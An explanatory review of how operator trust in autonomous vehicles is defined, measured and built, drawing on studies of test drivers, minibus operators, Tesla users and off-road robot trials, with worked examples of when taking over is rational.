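# Operator trust in autonomous vehicles: how it develops and how quickly it can be built for a new system

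## What operator trust means and how it is measured

An autonomous vehicle uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate for part or all of a trip. Many such vehicles still have an operator, a person on board or at a remote station who is responsible for supervising the vehicle and can take control of it. Companies developing autonomous vehicles employ trained, professional operators called test drivers or safety drivers.

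Operator trust is the operator's expectation that the vehicle will handle a situation acceptably, when the operator can't be certain of this and something is at risk. Researchers study it because it partly explains when people step in. Operators who trust the vehicle too much react late to its mistakes, while those who trust it too little repeatedly intervene when it is doing fine.

Suppose a test vehicle is driving down a city street at 40 km/h towards a delivery van that blocks half its lane, and a cyclist is about to pull out around the van. The vehicle has started to slow but hasn't yet moved over, and the operator has perhaps two seconds to decide whether to intervene. Leaving the vehicle in control is called reliance. Taking control is called a takeover, whether the operator does it unprompted or in response to a takeover request, the vehicle's signal to resume driving. The industry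 also uses "disengagement" for any end of automated driving during a trip, including when the system switches itself off, so a high count of disengagements doesn't prove that operators distrust the vehicle.

### Who has to watch the road

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. According to a handout from the education campaign PAVE (2026), the person in the seat is driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise the features constantly. At Level 3, the automation does the whole driving task and the person may stop watching, but must drive when the feature requests it. Levels 4 and 5 never require the person to take over.

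A Level 3 or 4 feature works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a Level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways.

Test drivers fit this scheme badly. The levels describe features rather than vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, and a feature intended for Level 4 still needs constant supervision while its developers are testing it. The test driver therefore watches the road the whole time, as at Level 2, while the software performs the entire driving task. Experiments rarely reproduce that combination. Most put people in a driving simulator for about two hours, according to *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review by researchers from several universities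 and BMW.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most researchers in the field use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance as a behaviour. Trustworthiness is a property of the vehicle, namely how well it can handle the situation.

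An operator's reliance on a vehicle can easily differ from their trust in it. A test driver may fully expect the vehicle to get past a van with a cyclist nearby, and still take over because the company forbids automated driving that close to a cyclist. Another may have doubts but leave the vehicle in control because there is no time to do anything better. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. Self-confidence here means the operator's expectation that they would handle the situation well by driving manually. Two operators with the same moderate trust in the vehicle can behave quite differently if one is a much more confident driver.

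Trust is calibrated when it matches what the vehicle can do in the current conditions. Overtrust exceeds the vehicle's capability, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See give an example of each from outside driving. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its automated navigation and failed to notice that it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped.

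Lee and See also divide the grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as passing forty parked vans while the test driver watched. Process is how it works. A test driver who knows how the software predicts a cyclist's path has some reason to expect it to behave well in an untested street layout. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A driver has little reason to trust a system built for dry motorways on a snowy side street, however good its record. They argue that trust tends to be volatile when it rests on only one of these grounds and sturdier when it rests on several.

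The order in which people acquire the components of trust is less clear. Research on close human relationships suggested that people start from predictable behaviour and develop faith last. Muir and Moray tested this idea in 1996 on people running a simulated industrial process and found the reverse, with faith coming first.

In 2015, Hoff and Bashir instead divided trust into three layers by where it comes from. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current conditions, such as the weather, the manoeuvre and how capable the operator feels. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the particular system, first by hearsay and then by experience. *Trust in automated vehicles* applies these layers to driving but treats the boundary between situational and learned trust as unclear,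 since people learn about a vehicle by going through situations with it. Its simpler scheme separates the expectations someone brings to the first drive from the adjustments they make afterwards.

The layers help in interpreting experiments. Disposition matters most when a person has little else to go on, so a trust rating from the first minutes with a new vehicle mostly reflects the person's disposition. Occupation also affects trust. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who work with automation daily, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Results from volunteers may therefore not carry over to professional operators.

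### The four outcomes of a takeover decision

The operator can let the vehicle proceed or take over, and the vehicle either would or would not have handled the situation safely on its own. The operator may therefore rightly let it proceed, wrongly let it proceed, rightly take over, or take over needlessly. Misjudging the scene with the van could mean an unnecessary stop in traffic or an injured cyclist.

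A hypothetical example shows why all four matter. Four operators each face the same 100 situations, and the vehicle would mishandle ten of them.

| Operator | Rightly left alone | Rightly stopped | Needlessly stopped | Wrongly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes over every time | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| B never takes over | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C takes over ten times | 88 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| D takes over ten times | 81 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

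A looks like the best supervisor if the company counts only the failures that slipped through, and B does if it counts only needless stops. B also makes 90 correct decisions out of 100, but only because the vehicle is usually fine. C and D take over equally often, at a rate that matches the vehicle's failure rate, so the number of takeovers can't distinguish them. Only the full row shows that D takes over in a tenth of the cases the vehicle would have mishandled and a tenth of those it would have handled, as would happen if D chose at random.

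*The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) treats the absence of both misuse and disuse as the sign of calibrated trust, so a study that looks for only one of them can't establish calibration. Checking for both still measures reliance directly and trust only indirectly, because an operator's willingness to take over also depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Such a table is hard to fill in on a real road because, after a takeover, someone has to work out from recordings or a simulation what the vehicle would have done. The outcome can be observed directly only when the operator lets the vehicle continue. Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more general objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration presupposes an "oracle" that can judge whether the machine was correct, and that no such oracle exists for many decisions. They accept that calibration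 works for well-defined problems, and a takeover is closer to a well-defined problem than most of the decisions they have in mind.

The objection to judging decisions by their outcomes still applies on the road. If a test driver brakes because a cyclist might swerve, and a replay later shows that the vehicle would have stopped in time, the table would list the braking as needless even though the decision was sensible.

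### Measuring trust

Questionnaires are the standard tool for measuring trust. A validated scale asks several questions about the same attitude, which lets researchers check that the answers are consistent. But drivers can't fill in a form while passing a van, so they answer afterwards, from memory.

A single rating is quicker, and researchers can repeat it during a drive. *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends using one-item ratings only where there is no alternative, and confirming the results in follow-up studies. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019) collected ratings continuously. Their 13 volunteers drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The volunteers reported their trust with two paddles on the steering wheel, pressing both for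 complete distrust, one for moderate trust and neither for complete trust. This method captures changes from second to second, but a driver who forgets about the paddles is recorded as trusting the system completely.

At the end of the drive, a large trailer ahead swerved to avoid a stopped vehicle, which the cruise control was poorly equipped to detect. Five of the ten drivers with usable data crashed. Among those who braked before any impact, drivers with higher trust tended to brake later (a correlation of 0.75). This is consistent with overtrust delaying takeovers, but alertness could account for part of the correlation because Liu and colleagues added up the trust ratings over the dangerous event itself. A driver who spotted the danger early would have both pressed the paddles and braked early.

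Takeovers are the most direct measure of reliance, and every test vehicle can log them. As a measure of trust, they have all the weaknesses already described, because they also depend on company rules, workload and self-confidence. In addition, obeying a takeover request may show that an operator trusts the warning without showing whether they trust the driving. Trust can also depend on how accurate the warnings are. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) describes an experiment that drew on earlier evidence that false alarms and misses both lower trust. Each volunteer had eight takeover events. All the requests were correct for one group, while four of the eight were either false alarms or misses for the others.

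Gaze is useful because it can be measured continuously. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between reported trust and monitoring, with drivers who trusted the automation more tending to check it less often. Gaze will probably be a weaker signal of trust in test drivers, because their job is to keep looking at the road. Looking at the road also doesn't prove that a driver has understood what is there.

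Posture is the other continuous measure. In the cruise-control experiment, most drivers moved their feet away from the pedals when they trusted the system completely and kept them on the pedals when they distrusted it. Two very cautious drivers did the opposite. This suggests that the same foot position can mean different things in different drivers, though two drivers are too few to explain why.

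### Ratings against hand position

In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), Petkac, Sato and colleagues checked whether questionnaires and posture agree as measures of trust. They had usable video of 25 of the 48 licensed drivers recruited for the original experiment at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Each driver went through eight simulated near misses at intersections and highway merges, while an experimenter steered the conflicting vehicle from a second simulator. The automation behaved identically for everyone, but the instructions differed. The "Level 2" group had to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, while the "Level 3" group only had to be ready to take over on request.

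The drivers completed two trust questionnaires before and after the scenarios. The researchers also scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top of the wheel) at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before the collision alert to half a second after it. Following an earlier study, they treated a higher hand position as a sign of lower trust.

The measures gave conflicting results. Hand position averaged 3.60 in the Level 2 group and 2.45 in the Level 3 group, which means clearly less trust in the Level 2 group if higher hands indicate less trust. Neither questionnaire showed a significant difference between the groups. Within the groups, hand position had almost no relationship with the questionnaire scores. The one significant correlation was the opposite of what was expected, since Level 3 drivers who reported more distrust held their hands lower.

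Petkac and colleagues' experiment can't show that behaviour captures something about trust that questionnaires miss, though their conclusion may be right. The Level 2 drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel, and following that instruction would produce the same gap whatever they felt about the automation. The researchers also report that drivers' hands moved gradually upward as the hazard approached, and interpret this as declining trust. The effect is tiny, and the reported p-value of 0.03 should be closer to 0.08 given the corrected degrees of freedom printed beside it. With 25 drivers, the lack of a difference in the questionnaires isn't strong evidence of equal trust either.

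The warning against treating the measures as interchangeable still holds. Hand position is an even less reliable measure of trust for test drivers, because when an employer prescribes where they keep their hands, that rule determines the measurement in advance.

### What one overall rating can hide

All of these measures can also be too general. Two operators might both give a new vehicle six out of ten, one because they would give it six for everything and the other because they would give it nine for following a lane and three for turning across oncoming traffic. They will supervise the same route very differently, but their identical scores don't show this. If a software update then improves the turns and worsens the lane-following, the second operator's overall score might not change.

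This misses what Lee and See called functional specificity, the degree to which trust distinguishes one function or mode of the automation from another. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, thinks the problem will grow as vehicles acquire conversational assistants. One assistant may suggest routes, explain hazards and help with handovers, and an overall trust rating may hide how differently a driver regards each service. Someone might happily take its route advice but refuse to let it attempt a difficult manoeuvre. Feng considers it an open question whether good advice also makes people rely more on the automated driving.

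Feng also separates five things that a single score combines: the trust people report, their intention to delegate, their actual use, their understanding of the system's limits, and their readiness to drive. In Feng's example, a vehicle nearing roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look up. The driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready." That might express confidence in the vehicle, politeness, or a real ability to take the wheel. Benk and Sokol similarly worry that calibration research "flattens" a decision into whether to trust or not. An operator near the van has other options, such as watching more closely or moving a foot to the brake.

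Both 2026 papers argue from earlier research and report no new experiment. Feng doesn't claim that every function needs its own rating. One general measure may be enough if it predicts the choices that matter. The developer of a new vehicle can check this by asking test drivers about particular manoeuvres and comparing their answers with the four outcomes for those manoeuvres.

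## When practised test drivers let the vehicle proceed and when they take over

There is little direct evidence on how practised test drivers decide when to let the vehicle proceed and when to take over. A good study would log drivers' choices from their first shift in a new vehicle, ask about their trust along the way, and check whether they chose as well after a few hours as after several months. The closest work is interviews with test drivers in China, interviews with bus drivers who supervised an autonomous minibus in England, and an on-road study of Dutch driving assessors. None of these followed test drivers' individual decisions over time, so most of the evidence is operators' own accounts of what they do.

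### How test drivers learn a vehicle's faults

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 test drivers in China for about an hour each. Between them, the drivers had worked for eight companies, and their experience ranged from six months to five and a half years. They supervised Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on city roads. The vehicles were meant to request a takeover or pull over when they couldn't handle a situation, but the drivers couldn't count on that. They had to judge from moment to moment whether the vehicle could manage on its own, and to take over before it got into trouble.

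Companies trained these drivers for a few weeks to several months. Trainees had some classroom teaching, then supervised a vehicle alongside a coach or senior driver, first on a proving ground and later on busy streets. One driver said about half of their group failed the exams. Many drivers thought the theory did little to help them understand the vehicle. One company, for instance, had warned its drivers that the radar often misses low objects. A driver there found the warning hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared, but remembered it well after being frightened once.

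According to Chu and colleagues, drivers' views of the vehicle develop in three stages. Before they start, their opinions come from the news and social media and may be much too positive or much too negative. Training corrects these opinions quickly, and daily work then refines them slowly. One interviewee was scared to get into the vehicle at first but grew more comfortable after a few days. Another needed about a year to get to know the car well and felt that their predictions were improving.

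These accounts are compatible, because the first driver was describing comfort and the second was describing prediction. A test driver needs prediction more, since comfort doesn't help much in deciding whether the vehicle has detected the cyclist behind the van. But each account is one person's memory, and Chu and colleagues had no log of decisions to check them against.

A change to the software or hardware can make even a year of experience out of date. The drivers had to revise their expectations after each change, and the engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what was different. One driver recalled an update with so many strange problems that even the engineers didn't know what was going on. Another nearly hit an obstacle while testing a fault that an engineer had supposedly fixed.

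The drivers also got little feedback on their judgement. Their companies paid less attention to how well they understood the vehicle after the novice period. For 23 of the 26 drivers, the automation shut down as soon as they took over. A driver who took over for a cyclist therefore never saw what the vehicle would have done, and could keep making the same takeover for months without learning that it was unnecessary.

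The test drivers discussed common navigation and perception problems with each other, swapped guesses about the causes and shared solutions. They learned most of what they knew about the technology from engineers who rode along during tests. One driver made a point of befriending engineers who were willing to explain things.

This informal teaching is patchy. One driver avoided asking their boss simple questions for fear of looking incompetent, and the colleagues they asked instead didn't always know the answers. Another kept guesses about faults private until they were certain. This is a bad habit for a test team to encourage, because the next driver of that vehicle would want to hear even an uncertain guess. Most of the drivers also understood the sensors much better than the software, and tended to suspect the hardware first when something went wrong. A driver who blames a dirty camera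 for a planning error may expect cleaning the lens to fix it.

### Fewer safety takeovers on a familiar bus route

*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) comes closer to showing how takeovers change with experience. The researchers interviewed all six operators of an autonomous minibus in Oxfordshire near the end of each of two service periods in 2023. The operators were experienced bus drivers whose company had picked them partly for their positive attitude to the trial.

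The first service ran for five weeks on a business park with a speed limit of 32 km/h. The bus left every 15 minutes on a circuit that took about 12 minutes, so an operator could pass the same junctions four times in an hour. The second service started a couple of months after the first ended and ran for seven weeks. Its route was a 10 km round trip to a railway station, with large roundabouts, heavier traffic and speeds of up to 65 km/h.

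Some operators were afraid when they first took the bus onto real roads, but the fear seems to have faded quickly. By the second service, all six were much more confident and made fewer takeovers for safety reasons. They had learned where the bus was likely to brake hard or swerve. In heavy traffic or with passengers on board, they sometimes took over just before those places, mainly to keep the ride comfortable and the bus on time.

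The operators had come to trust the vehicle more without becoming passive. Their reasons for taking over had also changed. An operator who steps in at a familiar junction to spare the passengers a jolt is predicting how the vehicle will behave, which a new operator couldn't do. A combined count of all these takeovers might hide both the growth in trust and the improvement in prediction.

It isn't clear how much of the change came from experience. The operators thought that the bus itself had improved, partly in response to problems they had reported, and a better bus needs fewer safety takeovers regardless of who supervises it. Flower and colleagues relied on the operators' own accounts and didn't compare them with measurements of their driving. They also found that the operators differed on what the system could do, even though automation experts had often been on the bus to answer questions.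 Neither service had a safety incident or near miss, which is reassuring about the operation as a whole but doesn't show how the operators would have handled a serious failure.

### When the company sets the standard

Two equally experienced test drivers may take over at different moments because they work for different companies. In Chu and colleagues' interviews, some companies put efficient testing and good data first, and asked drivers to be slower to take over. One driver explained that if you step in as soon as something feels wrong, nobody learns what the vehicle was about to do. Other companies put safety first, and a driver at one said their manager told them never to probe the vehicle's limits, so they rarely did.

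A takeover prevents harm and marks a moment for the company's engineers to examine later. Taking over early helps prevent harm, but it often cuts off the behaviour that the engineers want to see. Chu and colleagues describe the driver's task as a balance between preventing harm and letting engineers see that behaviour.

In calm conditions, most drivers followed the company's policy, but a few had their own preferences. One admitted to occasionally letting the car carry on behaving strangely when no other cars were around, to see what it would do, despite knowing this was against the rules. The driver clearly didn't expect the car to behave well, but left it in control partly because a mistake would probably have done little harm.

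Blame also affects the decision. Chinese law held the test driver responsible for traffic offences even when the automation had caused them, and a driver could lose licence points that no employer could restore. Eight of the 26 drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. One said drivers could be blamed either way, because they may be responsible for their part in a crash if they take over just before it, and have failed to do their job if they don't.

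All but two of the drivers said that supervising the vehicle took much more attention than driving manually. Few reported losing concentration, although their stints at the wheel usually lasted no more than an hour. Chu and colleagues suggest that the risk of city traffic and the drivers' professional training kept them alert. They also acknowledge that people may not want to tell an interviewer that they drift off at work, a caution that applies to everything the drivers said about their own performance.

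### What drivers do in an emergency

Drivers said that when they sensed danger, they took over by instinct, without thinking about company guidelines. Several said they would do so even if it was too late to prevent the crash. Twenty-one of the 26 drivers would rather take control in a risky situation even if the vehicle's decision might be right. One said this would still be true after many cases in which the vehicle had been right and the driver wrong.

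The drivers studied by Chu and colleagues preferred their own judgement to the vehicle's. At first this looks like undertrust, because drivers should interfere less if experience keeps showing that the vehicle handles emergencies better than they do. Chu and colleagues contrast this result with two earlier studies, in which people under time pressure tended to accept an automated system's suggestions. They think their drivers behaved differently partly because they couldn't see quickly enough what the vehicle had decided to do.

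People with very little experience of automation have behaved differently on the road. *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, a 2023 report from the US university transport centre Safe-D, examined what drivers do when a vehicle makes an evasive manoeuvre on its own. After a brief period with the vehicle, most participants let it complete the manoeuvre, and those who intervened did so safely. Safe-D takes this as a sign that most participants trusted the system enough not to intervene.

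The evidence doesn't support reading this contrast as novices trusting too quickly and professionals being rightly wary. The Safe-D participants were reacting to a real event, whereas Chu and colleagues' drivers were telling an interviewer what they would do. Participants who let the manoeuvre finish may also have been surprised or lacked time to respond. Letting it finish was the right choice if the vehicle was avoiding the obstacle properly, since grabbing the wheel halfway through could have caused a collision.

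### Takeovers to keep traffic moving

Drivers take over for reasons besides danger. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight professional driving assessors on Dutch roads, all senior examiners who train new examiners. They were highly practised at judging driving, but they weren't test drivers and had no long experience with this vehicle.

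The researchers imitated an automated lane-keeping system, a Level 3 feature, driving in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They used a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, in which a hidden human plays the part of the automation. A professional driver in front did all the driving, while each assessor sat in the back behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a live video of the road ahead. The assessors "took over" by pressing two buttons on their wheel, and they thought aloud during the drive.

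The experimental part of the drive lasted 73 minutes on average, after about 12 minutes of practice. The eight assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests in total. Four of the urgent requests followed a non-urgent one that had gone unanswered or otherwise escalated. The assessors also took over 43 times without any request, or roughly once every 13 or 14 minutes, counting time in manual mode.

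Many of the assessors' comments about these unprompted takeovers concerned other road users. The system left large gaps and drove slowly, and the assessors wanted to close up, change lanes or avoid annoying the people behind. One said they took over because otherwise "you don't flow well with the other traffic". That assessor might have been quite sure that the system would stay safely in its lane, but they expected good driving to include keeping up with the traffic as well.

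The assessors kept monitoring the road even though the instructions allowed them to stop. They checked their mirrors, looked for escape routes and tried to work out why the system was asking them to take over. One glanced briefly at a phone, but such lapses were rare. Another said he stayed alert out of professional habit. So a person can supervise a new system carefully within the first hour if they already have the habit from another job. The study can't show whether the assessors' trust was well founded, because nobody checked which of the 43 takeovers were needed.

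The count of 43 also needs care because it doesn't separate takeovers required at motorway exits from those the assessors chose to make. Experimenters ran the sessions differently, and two of them more often let a situation escalate, for example by allowing a large gap to open ahead, which led to many unprompted takeovers. Thinking aloud may have made the assessors more attentive than usual. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a large language model to find the themes in the transcripts. Other models found broadly similar themes, but the researchers didn't compare them with themes identified independently by human analysts.

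### Why Tesla customers disengage

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla owners and users about why they take over from the automation. Most of them (82%) used both Autopilot, Tesla's standard driver assistance, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 feature that also worked on city streets. They were customers rather than test drivers, but their situation resembles a test driver's more than most laboratory experiments do, because FSD Beta required constant supervision and made many mistakes.

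Many of the drivers' reasons for taking over would be familiar to a test driver. They took over when the car jerked the wheel, steered towards other traffic or seemed about to run a red light. They also took over before anything had gone wrong. One described doing so during a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic. The car might well have accelerated through comfortably, but the driver didn't want to risk it. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows whether the car would have crashed.

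Like the Dutch assessors, the customers worried about other people. They disengaged the system to spare passengers discomfort, to avoid angering other drivers, or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them. One turned it off near a woman walking her dog, thinking the car probably wouldn't hit her but might make a ridiculous turn in front of her.

Other reasons customers had for driving manually have no real equivalent in a test driver's job. Customers switched the system off because they were in a hurry or felt like driving. Some avoided it when tired, because supervising FSD Beta took more effort than driving themselves. That agrees with what the Chinese test drivers said about attention, but a test driver can't drive manually all the way home, as a customer can, and still be doing the test. Several customers also kept the system off in new cities, or tried an update on a few familiar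 stretches of road and then stopped using the system until the next update. Companies send test drivers to new cities and give them buggy updates to find out what happens.

Customers' takeover rates therefore can't be used to estimate test drivers' rates. Customers are more useful for identifying reasons for taking over that a developer might forget to ask about, such as embarrassment. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their participants through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men, so they weren't typical customers. The study also doesn't rank the reasons by how often they led to a disengagement on the road.

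### Interventions under fixed rules, off road

In some military trials, operators had much less freedom to decide. *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004), a study for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares why and how remote operators of a semi-autonomous vehicle intervened in arid and wooded terrain, and how long they took to understand the vehicle's surroundings before acting. A companion paper, *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004), concludes that one operator could control two such vehicles in either terrain.

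*An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, by Schipani of the US Army Research Laboratory, gives detailed figures from what appear to be the same trials. The vehicle was a 1.6-tonne four-wheel-drive robot that navigated between preset points. Its operator rode in another vehicle and watched a screen with a map, camera images and status messages.

| Terrain | Missions | Completed | Interventions | Interventions per 100 missions |
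|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arid | 177 | 171 | 48 | 27 |
| Wooded | 181 | 155 | 177 | 98 |
| Urban | 288 | 264 | 106 | 37 |

Operators intervened more than three times as often per mission in the woods as in the desert. Most of the difference probably reflects what the robot could manage rather than lower trust in it, because the test rules allowed operators to intervene only under about 15 tightly defined conditions. One such condition was that the robot had backed up three times and still couldn't find a way past an obstacle. The operators' individual habits could also have affected the totals, since only two civilian technicians operated the robot in the main trials. One had about a year of experience with remotely operated vehicles, and the other had about three weeks with this system.

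Experts' expectations of difficulty didn't reliably predict interventions either. On the arid site, 45 of the 48 interventions came on the course the planners considered harder. In the woods, the course they considered easier had 110 interventions and the other had 67. Schipani reports that bad weather had changed the ground on routes that were meant to be easy. An operator who had learned to relax on the easy course would have had to relearn when to intervene there after the rain.

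Intervening was also hard work. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators' workload in the woods averaged 7.75 during interventions and 2.4 the rest of the time. The gap may be exaggerated, because Schipani recorded the maximum score when an operator was too busy to answer. It still suggests that operators have a reason to delay taking control that is unrelated to how well they expect the vehicle to perform.

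### What disengagement reports can show

The largest public records of test drivers' interventions are the disengagement reports that companies file with regulators. For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing on the state's roads to report their disengagements and the distance they had driven each year. Companies had to report failures of the technology and takeovers that were necessary for safety, so they had to judge whether a merely cautious takeover counted.

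Such records can show the situations in which automated driving tends to end. Nordhoff and De Winter summarise earlier research on these records and similar vehicle data. Drivers took over ahead of bad weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles and curves, among other things. Systems disengaged themselves because of problems with sensors, maps, communication or hardware. A developer can use these patterns to decide what to fix and where to send vehicles next. For example, if a company's vehicles repeatedly disengage at the same kind of junction, there may be a problem worth investigating.

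The reports are much weaker evidence about the driver's judgement. A takeover decision has four possible outcomes. The reports mostly omit the two in which the driver let the vehicle proceed, and they don't distinguish between the two in which the driver took over.

Disengagement rates can be misleading, as a hypothetical case shows. Two companies run identical vehicles for 10,000 km each, and each fleet meets ten situations that the vehicle would mishandle. The first company tells its drivers to step in at the slightest doubt. They take over 100 times and catch all ten failures. The second wants more data and tells its drivers to hold off. They take over 15 times and catch eight of the failures, and the other two happen to end in near misses. The first company reports a disengagement every 100 km and the second one every 667 km. The vehicles are the same and the second company was lucky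 to avoid a crash, but a reader comparing the rates might conclude that it has a much better vehicle, or drivers who know it better.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Disengagements could become less frequent because drivers are learning to trust the vehicle, because engineers are improving it, or because the company has changed its instructions or moved to easier roads. The Oxfordshire operators took over less often for safety reasons in their second service, but even two rounds of interviews could not separate the effect of their experience from that of improvements to the bus.

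A company that wants to study its drivers' judgement needs its own records. It can replay takeovers in simulation and look for near misses where the driver didn't take over. It would also have to record how long each driver had used that software version, so that it could compare drivers with hours of experience and drivers with months of it on the same manoeuvre, under the same instructions. Public totals don't allow this comparison because they don't link each decision to the driver's experience.

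### A rule for deciding when to take over

According to the interviews, many test drivers come to think well of their vehicle but still take over at the first sign of danger. A simple calculation illustrates how the stakes can make this reasonable, though test drivers don't actually work through it.

Let p be the chance that the vehicle will fail in the situation at hand, and L the loss if nobody prevents the failure. Let c be the cost of taking over, which might include a delay, a spoiled test or an annoyed driver behind. Assume for now that taking over always prevents the failure. Leaving the vehicle in control then has an expected cost of p × L, and taking over costs c. The driver should take over when p × L is greater than c, or in other words when

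p > c/L.

Suppose that a collision with the cyclist would be 200 times as bad as taking over. The driver should then take over if the chance of failure is above 1/200, or 0.5%. A driver who is 99% confident in the vehicle thinks there is a 1% chance of failure, so the driver should take over. The expected harm from letting the vehicle proceed would be twice that from taking over.

If the driver's estimate is right, about 99 out of 100 such takeovers will prove needless, and the driver will have given up 100 units to avoid an expected loss of 200. Someone judging only by outcomes might well conclude that the driver severely undertrusts the vehicle. The 21 Chinese drivers who prefer to take control even when the vehicle may be right could be reasoning roughly this way, or they could equally be overrating themselves. There is no way to tell which, because nobody has measured how likely they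 thought a failure was.

The threshold moves with the situation, even if trust stays the same:

| Hypothetical situation | c | L | Take over if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist beside a van, clear road behind | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Same cyclist, lorry close behind | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Plastic cone on an empty road | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The driver with 99% confidence takes over in the first case and leaves the vehicle alone in the other two. The second case matters in practice because hard braking can itself cause a crash. The drivers in Chu and colleagues' study said their cautious vehicles were at risk of being rear-ended, and that novices sometimes failed to watch the traffic behind them. The third case resembles that of the driver who let the car misbehave on an empty road out of curiosity.

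Company rules also affect c and L. A company that asks its drivers to wait before taking over so that it can collect better data is in effect raising c, because an early takeover now loses data the company values. A company that threatens to dismiss drivers after an accident raises L for the driver, regardless of how the accident affects anyone else.

The rule so far holds only if the driver never makes a mistake after taking over. If they make one with probability q, and the loss is again L, taking over has an expected loss of c + q × L and the threshold rises to c/L + q. If q is 1%, the threshold in the first case becomes 1.5%, and the driver who is 99% confident in the vehicle should leave it in control. Earlier research summarised by Nordhoff and De Winter suggests that people tend to disengage automation when they trust themselves more than they trust it. The calculation leads to much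 the same rule when c is small, provided that both kinds of confidence are accurate.

### The value and danger of waiting

A real driver can also wait a moment before deciding. Near the van, a driver who waits another second might be able to tell whether the vehicle has detected the cyclist and is starting to move over. But at 40 km/h the vehicle travels about 11 metres in that second, which leaves less room to stop if it hasn't detected the cyclist.

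Suppose that p is 2%, that c and L are still 1 and 200, and that an immediate takeover always works. Taking over at once means a loss of 1 unit, and never taking over means an average loss of 4. A driver who waits will see for certain whether the vehicle is failing and will take over only if it is, but there is a chance r that the takeover comes too late. The expected loss from waiting is p × (c + r × L).

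If late takeovers fail 10% of the time (r = 10%), waiting has an expected loss of 0.02 × (1 + 20), or 0.42 units, less than half the loss from taking over immediately. If r is 60%, the expected loss from waiting is 2.42 units, so taking over immediately is better. The two options are equal when r is 24.5%. Real drivers won't know r this precisely, and waiting an extra second rarely gives them certainty, so waiting is less attractive than it is in this calculation.

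The remote operators in the off-road trials were often in an easier position because they had more time. When their robot had backed away from an obstacle three times and signalled for help, they could usually study the screens for a while without making things worse. On a city street, the driver can run out of time to choose. One driver interviewed by Chu and colleagues said that some situations develop too fast for anyone to change the outcome.

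Experience could make waiting safer because the driver learns what to look for. Someone who has watched the vehicle pass dozens of vans may know that it normally starts to move over about 25 metres before the van. If it reaches 20 metres and is still going straight, they have good reason to take over. A newcomer who trusts the vehicle just as much overall doesn't know when it should move over. They can take over early and risk a needless stop, or wait for a clearer sign that may come too late.

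## How trust and takeovers affect each other

Trust affects whether a test driver takes over, and taking over affects later trust because it changes what the driver learns about the vehicle. Kraus describes trust as the link between a system's properties and people's decisions about when to use it. For example, a driver who leaves the vehicle in control as it approaches a cyclist near a van finds out whether it can get past, while a driver who takes over doesn't. What each driver learns then affects how much they trust the vehicle the next time. As a result, two operators who start with slightly different trust in the same vehicle can end up with very different levels of trust.

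Researchers have studied the feedback between trust and takeovers almost entirely with students and other volunteers, in laboratories or online. None of the experiments below involved test drivers.

### Experiments in a simulated milk plant

In the classic experiments, reported in Muir and Moray (1996), *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, people supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant rather than a vehicle. They could leave the automation in control or do the work by hand. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Otherwise, with a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. If the same is true on the road, an odd but harmless twitch of the steering wheel could reduce an operator's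 trust in a vehicle even if the trip goes well.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and did not replicate their finding that faith in the automation comes first. Faith wasn't the best predictor of the undergraduates' overall trust.

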